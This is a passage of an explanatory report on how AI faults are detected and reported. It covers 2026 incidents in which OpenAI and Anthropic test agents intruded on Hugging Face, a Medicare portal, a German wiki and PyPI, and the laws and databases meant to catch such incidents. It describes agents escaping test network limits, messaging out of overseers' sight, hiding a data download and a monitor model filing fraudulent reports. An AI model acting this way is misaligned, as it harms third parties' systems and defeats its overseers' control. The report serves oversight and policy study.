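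Posts that mentioned depression after the move to GPT-5 suggest that even a complaint purely about a repair can describe real suffering. The developer need not undo the repair, but it can announce the change in advance, let people save their conversations, and direct those who are struggling to human help. De Freitas's data can't show how much a warning would help, because OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 ahead of time and negative posts still rose.

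## AI agents on other people's systems, 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) acted without permission on systems whose owners weren't using the agents and often didn't know an AI was involved. By contrast, people who missed GPT-4o knew which company to complain to.

None of the agents in the four cases below was a released product in ordinary use. OpenAI was testing or training the agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal, and apparently also those that filled a German wiki with messages. Anthropic was testing the Claude models that got into three organisations' systems. Some were versions of models the companies also sell, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, but ran without the released versions' usual safeguards. Time to detection is therefore measured from an agent's first unauthorised action, not from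 a release.

### A wiki moderator who saw only spam

DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents began using it as a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison lists the main dates up to July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a wiki's sandbox page |
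| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and deletes them as spam |
| 16 June | A week with about 13,000 edits begins |
| 22 June | The activity stops |
| 1 and 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish a report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not disclosed the episode |

The moderator noticed within nine days but had no obvious reason to suspect an AI company. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts in all, so about three-quarters came in the week from 16 June, after the moderator's first clean-up. A message to OpenAI on 2 June could have prevented most of the exposure if somebody there had recognised the agents.

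Willison presumes that the activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew of it roughly a month after the first posts, and the public learned of it 74 days later. The agents may instead have finished their tasks.

The wiki's edit history was public, so the four researchers could restore the deleted pages without OpenAI's help. SiliconANGLE names them as Thomas Larsen, Spencer Kitts, Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx. Other people then searched similar records. Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. The statistics page also recorded their queries for FBI crime data and someone's access key. Agents had made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Volunteers were still finding new sites a few days after the first report,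 according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Such searches work only where a site publishes its logs, and they can't always identify the developer. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that Transluce found unexpected activity on several federal and state websites but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

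When an AI agent acts on someone else's website, the owner sees only requests from an unfamiliar address, which could also come from a spammer or a human attacker. Grok's victims weren't users either, but their problem was different because the pictures appeared under Grok's name. The website owner's logs record what arrived and what changed, while the developer's logs record what the agent was trying to do, so often neither side can tell what happened from its own logs alone.

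### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side of this case comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
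| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
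| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face knew of an intrusion within five days of its start, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own part in it. Responders began mitigation the same day. They stopped the tests, cut off most of the agents' network access and removed the administrator accounts the agents had created.

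The two companies connected the incidents by comparing evidence. While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation, though OpenAI's report doesn't give the date. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on an OpenAI talk at a security conference.

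OpenAI would probably have reached Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had not announced the intrusion publicly, because the alert had no apparent link to that announcement. But the alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI reports no alert during the intrusion.

OpenAI had three earlier warnings. In June, responders traced the alert to a cybersecurity test and knew about the message board, yet the test continued. OpenAI repaired the damage it found on 5 July, but its incident-response leaders still did not understand what the communication between agents meant. The company might well have prevented the intrusion if it had kept the tests stopped until they understood it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

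Outsiders can't fully check this account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to review only events from 7 to 13 July, so their 91-page analysis doesn't cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings or the alert of 19 July. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. A developer can have good reasons to withhold logs, since they may contain a victim's secrets, but it could still show them in confidence to a reviewer whose job includes assessing the developer's decisions.

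Hugging Face's records showed the agents' activity from the affected company's side, which OpenAI's records did not. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, concluded that the agent had been mapping out what it could do and was not trying to break things, according to Fortune (2026).

### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare case public. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had obtained non-public files from a health statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show when each side learned of the incident.

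| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June UTC) | The agent gains access |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
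| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

The agency confirmed the problem 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least 29 to report it, and the agency took five to see the email and confirm the problem. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI may have spent some of the 29 days checking what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The portal's weakness apparently remained open during that time, and someone else could have exploited it. Retraining or stopping the agent doesn't fix a weakness in another organisation's system, so mitigation in a case like this includes telling the system's owner. With a flattering chatbot, the developer can fix the whole problem itself.

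OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency then reported the matter to the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI could have alerted the centre when it emailed the agency.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. The agency began strengthening its security, and the responsible minister asked it to move the data from the old portal to a better-protected platform. The government also looked into three other health and crime-statistics sites where OpenAI's agents might have been active. The deputy prime minister said those visits appeared entirely normal.

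### Anthropic's search of past tests

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incident takes place |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all cybersecurity tests |
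| 24 July | It has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |

Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest incident, but found it within about a day of starting to look. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation, where Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

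Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. If it had waited for complaints, it might never have learned of the incidents.

An outside alarm responded quickly in one of the three cases. Claude had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security system automatically removed it after roughly an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. This was the fastest correction in any of the four cases, and it did not depend on identifying the package's author. But the removal did not lead Anthropic to the incident, which the company found in its own logs weeks or months later.

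Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the tests had no internet access. Either company could have found the mistake by reading the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI has described separate incidents in tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two organisations running a test together need to agree on which of them monitors it.

### What a search of stored logs can find

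Anthropic's search was quick partly because it was narrow. An agent that reaches the internet from a test that should have no connection leaves a clear trace. Searching for any harmful action is much harder, especially when the task allows the agent to go online. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to the tabled documents. If software flagged only one run in a million, people would still have to check 1,000 runs in every billion.

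That may help explain why OpenAI was still reporting old incidents in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four new incidents critical. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, all four happened in June and OpenAI found three only in August or September. In one, an agent paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, an agent downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. OpenAI's public list by then had 19 incidents, most from May or June.

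Existing labels don't reliably narrow the search. In another of the June incidents, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without authorisation. The AI model that graded the task marked some answers right and others wrong, but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.

The number of incidents a developer's search finds is little guide to how many it missed, but incidents discovered by outsiders can help estimate the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that website owners and researchers find ten incidents, six of which the developer's own search had already found. The search then seems to catch about 60% of incidents, so if it found 30 altogether, the true total would be about 50. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both sides to find. The method also requires the developer to state which incidents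 it knew about before outsiders reported them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's search, or at least its disclosure, was incomplete. On 25 September it reported that agents had used public information on US financial and census websites in unexpected ways. On the same day, Transluce reported that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke write that OpenAI was reviewing Transluce's report. The department checked its own systems and found no sign of impact, so an owner's records can also help rule out harm.

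A developer can search its tests widely because it keeps the logs. It could not search as widely for faults in a released agent if the customer had a zero-retention agreement or ran the agent on its own machines. The developer would then depend much more on the people whose systems the agent had entered.

### The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic added

OpenAI's main change is to expand chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Before the intrusion, OpenAI mostly used it on its own staff's use of coding agents, and much less on training and tests. It now aims to cover every research task in which a model can use tools.

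Under the new procedure, OpenAI also wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe ones to page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, since most alarms about rare events are false, but pausing a test is far less disruptive than taking a public service offline.

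OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing the details of the incident. The earlier alerts also show that a warning achieves little unless someone is required to act on it, so the duty to pause may matter more than the extra day.

AI models that monitor agents can fail in the same way as the agents. The latest incident on OpenAI's list dates from 6 October, after these changes began. According to Financiarul, a model assigned to automatic checking tried to upload fraudulent reports about evaluation results. OpenAI is also adding alarms that don't depend on a model's honesty. They monitor network traffic and the machines that run the agents.

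Anthropic has promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check outside testing firms more rigorously. Its July account gives no time limits for alerts or for pausing a test. A summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

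In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting such behaviour to the public and disclosed six new incidents (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). The company also says it notifies organisations when it finds that its models may have affected their systems. But both measures depend on OpenAI already knowing about the problem. To help a system owner who notices a problem first, a developer could publish the network addresses its agents use and a contact that staff monitor day and night. DseWiki's moderator could then have looked up where the edits came from, provided the agents were using those addresses.

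## Laws that set deadlines for incident reports

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered a Medicare portal. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* notes that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

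In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting requirement took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

### How long developers have

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
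|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed its safety chapter | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
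| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider becomes aware of the incident and finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority such as the police |
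| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state |

New York's entry for the start of the clock follows the governor's description of the law when she signed it.

Article 55 gives no number of days. Its wording, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also obliges developers to track serious incidents and report possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice does set deadlines in days, and it also asks for an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the chapter on safety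 and security, and Meta signed none of it. Meta, unlike OpenAI, has therefore not agreed to definite limits and could argue about what counts as undue delay.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to run a power grid. The EU planned to apply its rules for these systems from August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to until they take effect.

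Under Article 73, the provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI waited to complete its own investigation before sharing anything, and it has since apologised for doing so.

Article 73 could also affect how a provider corrects a fault. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause. A rollback seems compatible with this rule if the provider keeps the faulty version, its settings and its logs, but overwriting the faulty version might not be.

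SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California but allow only 72 hours to report it. From January, a company covered by all three laws will therefore have to report within three days, so California's 15-day limit will matter much less.

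Each of these deadlines depends on when the developer becomes aware of the fault. If a fault goes live on 1 March and the developer recognises it on 31 March, a 15-day limit expires on 15 April. The law does not shorten the 30 days before detection. It might even lengthen them slightly, because a company that is slow to conclude that something went wrong also gets a later deadline. Article 73 partly guards against this by requiring only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

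### Which faults would have been reportable

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
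- serious harm to property or the environment

California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. The term covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from a loss of control over the model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

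The table applies both definitions to the cases of 2025 and 2026, including several that happened before the laws applied. The answers are an interpretation.

| Case | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | No, unless it seriously harmed someone's health | No |
| Claude's degraded answers | No | No |
| Goblin habit | No | No |
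| Grok's sexualised images | Plausibly, as an infringement of fundamental rights | No |
| Deaths alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits | Yes, if ChatGPT contributed | Probably not |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Disputed | Not clearly |

Claude's faults are the easiest to judge because people lost only time and patience, which don't count under either law. If a faulty answer had brought down part of a power grid, the EU might have required a report within two days. Without that kind of damage, the same fault would not have been reportable, no matter how many people encountered it.

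These laws base reporting on how severe the worst result is and mostly ignore how widely a fault spreads. If the GPT-4o update had wasted one minute for each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the total would be about 950 years of human time, but it still wouldn't count as a serious incident. A law could instead require a report when a fault affects a certain share of a service's answers. The GPT-4o update and the misrouted Claude requests would then probably qualify, and the goblins would not. But regulators would also receive many reports about slow servers and awkward wording, and they would have to define a fault, which developers found hard.

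The lawsuits against OpenAI show that it can be unclear when a reporting deadline starts. The EU's definition includes indirect causes, so it would cover a suicide that a chatbot contributed to. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had ten days to report after becoming aware of ChatGPT's involvement. Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025, which would make the deadline 5 September at the latest. But they allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged his messages before he died, and it is unclear whether a company is "aware" of something that its software flagged but no person read.

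A company that denies in court that its product caused a death may not want to tell a regulator that it did. The Commission has tried to reduce this reluctance by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The death also happened in California, and the Commission was interested in whether later incidents affected organisations in the EU, which suggests that location matters.

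The EU's approach is poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single occurrence. Their examples involve several systems, such as pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, though nobody had agreed to raise them. The criticism also applies to one chatbot that feeds a delusion over many conversations, because no single reply is an incident that a developer could date and report.

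Incidents involving agents come closer to the legal thresholds than those involving chatbots, but most still fall below them. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. California's clause on deception might cover a model that, according to OpenAI's list, tried to upload fraudulent reports about evaluation results in October 2026. For the clause to apply, California would have to decide that the attempt showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

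### Whether the EU's duty covers tests

Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company recovered, nobody was hurt, and the intrusion broke no critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) in support of their doubt, although Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future ones may not be.

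Some incidents might not have to be reported. For example, an agent could copy a small firm's files and leave everything in working order. If the files contained no personal data, the harm might be too small to count as serious harm to property, and no fundamental right would obviously be at stake. A developer that had signed the Code could still have to report the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Meta, which did not sign, could dispute that it had to.

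The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a test, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said that the rules do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

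Under the official's answer, a developer's duty to report would, oddly, depend on where the agent went after it got out, which the developer often can't tell straight away. An agent that entered a hospital's system in Lyon would create a duty in the EU, but the same agent in Ohio might not. The safe course for a developer is to send a short report in both cases and let the regulator decide whether it has jurisdiction.

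### What the Commission has done so far

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission on their agents' hacks |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 24 or 29 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
| By 9 September | The Commission confirms that it has received an incident report from OpenAI |
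| October | It asks OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents |
| 24 November | It has both companies' replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could start within weeks |

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission in July before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The dates when each company recognised its incidents and published them imply that OpenAI briefed the Commission within about a day of recognition and Anthropic within six days. A briefing isn't necessarily a formal report, and Fischer and Presta note that the AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

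The AI Office's August requests covered more than incidents. In some, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq. The reporting deadlines don't limit how long a developer takes to detect a fault, but a regulator can learn from the answers whether the developer would notice one. The other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, so the often repeated figure of 30 doesn't mean that the AI Office asked 30 companies about monitoring.

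Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Monday, while the 29th was a Saturday, and because Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. Companies may also have received requests on different days.

The September report came to light because journalists asked about DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report and that officials were examining it, but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos*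 (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to define its own standards for when and how to report such incidents.

In October the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. A spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though several news reports called this an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

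The AI Office's mildest power is to request information. It can also evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system would hurt a company more than a fine. An order would also help users more, since a fine doesn't remove the fault.

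### Who can complain to the EU

A regulator that relies on developers' reports learns only what developers have noticed and chosen to pass on. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office opened three channels for reports from other people.

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
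| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a developer, such as engineers and contractors | Anything that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust | Yes |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model | Suspected breaches of the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55, which include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The moderator of DseWiki therefore could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report what its agents did. He could not use the downstream channel either, because he had built nothing on OpenAI's models.

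Companies that build on a model are better placed because they send many requests, keep their own logs and may notice a change before the developer does. But they have to explain why they qualify, make a reasoned case and email a signed form, and the complaint must concern a breach of the law. The AI Act doesn't forbid bad answers, so a firm whose product got worse in August 2025 because Anthropic had misrouted its requests would have had no breach to allege and would have done better to contact Anthropic.

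Officials may learn the most about detection from the whistleblower tool. Staff can report that colleagues saw an alert and let a test continue, or that a warning about a model's tone never reached the people who decided on its launch. Through the tool's secure inbox, officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity, so they can check a vague first message. However, none of the three channels has a guaranteed response time, and none is designed to get a live fault fixed within days.

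California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public through the same system that developers use. The system would not have covered a report from someone like the wiki's moderator, because spam on a wiki falls far short of a critical safety incident.

### California's plans for a wider law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Developers know most about their models, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. The study supports this approach but calls the law only a first step. It urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and treats how that information is sorted as a choice that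 will shape the state's oversight for years.

A high reporting threshold makes it hard to gather that evidence. OpenAI had publicly listed 19 incidents by October 2026. If none of them qualified under SB 53, as Fischer and Presta's reading suggests, California would have received no incident reports under the law about the kind of failure that worried it most that year.

Some of the study's contributors have moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One of its writers now works for Anthropic, another for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers for OpenAI.

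California's government published its own recommendations on 18 November, after an order by Governor Gavin Newsom. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones. The state would widen incident reporting and set minimum safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and in an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown. These proposals need new legislation to take effect.

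OpenAI supports part of this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not cover DseWiki, where the agents mostly wrote on pages anybody could edit, or any of the faults in this history that concerned what a chatbot told its users.

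Wider reporting requirements create more work for the people who read the reports. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If California lowered its threshold to cover individual conversations and received one report for each of these users, the few cases in which the model had made things worse would be very hard to find. A threshold based on confirmed failures, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's system, would produce few enough reports for a small office to read.

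Singer, Ziosi and colleagues raise a more general objection to acting early, which they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government may lock in bad rules if it responds too soon, or leave people unprotected if it waits. Reporting duties are a less risky way to act early, because a state that collects too much information can stop asking for it. A shutdown order is much harder to undo, at least for customers whose products stopped working.

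The emergency power has practical problems too. If one urgent report in 20 described a danger that a shutdown would avert, an office that ordered a shutdown after every report would interrupt the service needlessly 19 times out of 20. But if the office always waited for proof, it might act too late to prevent harm. An order also can't disable copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. In the agent incidents of 2026, switching off the public service would not have stopped the agents, because they were running in tests. The recommendation that developers prepare a way to contain their models at every stage addresses such cases better than an order to close a product.

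### Whether a report can arrive in time

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning and timely correction among the official purposes of Article 73. A report can serve these purposes only if it arrives while people are still encountering the fault, so the time between recognising the fault and repairing it has to be longer than the legal deadline. The next table applies a 15-day limit to four faults, as if the law had required a report on each.

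| Fault | From recognition to the main repair | When a 15-day report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 3 to 9 hours | About two weeks after the repair |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 2 days | 13 days after the repair |
| ChatGPT's replies to people in distress | 60 days, counted from OpenAI's public acknowledgement | 45 days before the repair |
| Agent in the Medicare portal | At least 29 days until OpenAI warned the agency | At least 14 days before the warning |

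Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have been too slow for the cases that were corrected quickly. In the case of the distressed users, a report could have reached a regulator six weeks before OpenAI updated GPT-5. The regulator would still have had to act on it usefully, such as by asking why OpenAI had not yet changed the model. Six weeks might not have been enough for that, since the AI Office heard about the Hugging Face intrusion in July and sent OpenAI its formal questions in October.

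A reporting deadline might not have helped in the Medicare case, even though the case looks like the best argument for one because the portal's weakness stayed open while OpenAI investigated. All five rules in the first table send the report to a regulator, and none makes the developer warn the owner of the affected system. A report to Sacramento or Brussels would have helped Australia only if the regulator there had forwarded it.

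Reports have a better chance of preventing the next incident. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* that reports reveal where a developer's evaluations and documentation fell short, so that regulators can adjust their requirements. He adds that this works only if the reports are compatible across borders. At present, the same intrusion could have a five-day reporting deadline under the EU's Code but not count as an incident in California, so counts from the two places would not be comparable.

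A report can also prompt other developers to look for the same fault, if they hear about it. OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted a search in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, in confidence, Anthropic would have had no reason to look until the Office passed the warning on.

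## Public incident databases and pooled user reports

Anyone can read public incident databases, unlike confidential reports to a regulator. But most database entries come from the press, so a fault has usually become news before it is listed. Users' reports could reveal faults sooner if somebody collected them and looked for patterns.

### How editors build the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its founders took inspiration from CVE, the standard list of security flaws in software. According to the database's own history, contributors to the first collection searched Google for keywords and read relevant links from the top three pages of results. By 2024, the database held over 750 incidents drawn from more than 3,000 outside reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*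 (2024).

Anyone can now submit a report, and human editors decide what to do with it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the event it describes. If ten newspapers cover one event, the database should contain ten reports and one incident. Before creating an incident, editors check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the evidence is adequate.

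The harm can be fairly minor, such as an unjustified account suspension, but editors normally leave out downtime, degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience unless these had meaningful further effects. Claude's degraded answers and the goblin habit would therefore probably not qualify, and they also fell outside the reporting laws.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Database editors can record an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but they usually don't record one in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. They also normally exclude errors that never got beyond testing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

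The number of incidents is a poor guide to exposure, because one incident can represent any number of bad outputs. Editors don't create a separate record for every post or image in a campaign, so the database could list Grok's millions of sexualised pictures as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues say that how to count harm that one model spreads across many people is still an open problem.

### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

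The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, leaves the sorting to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
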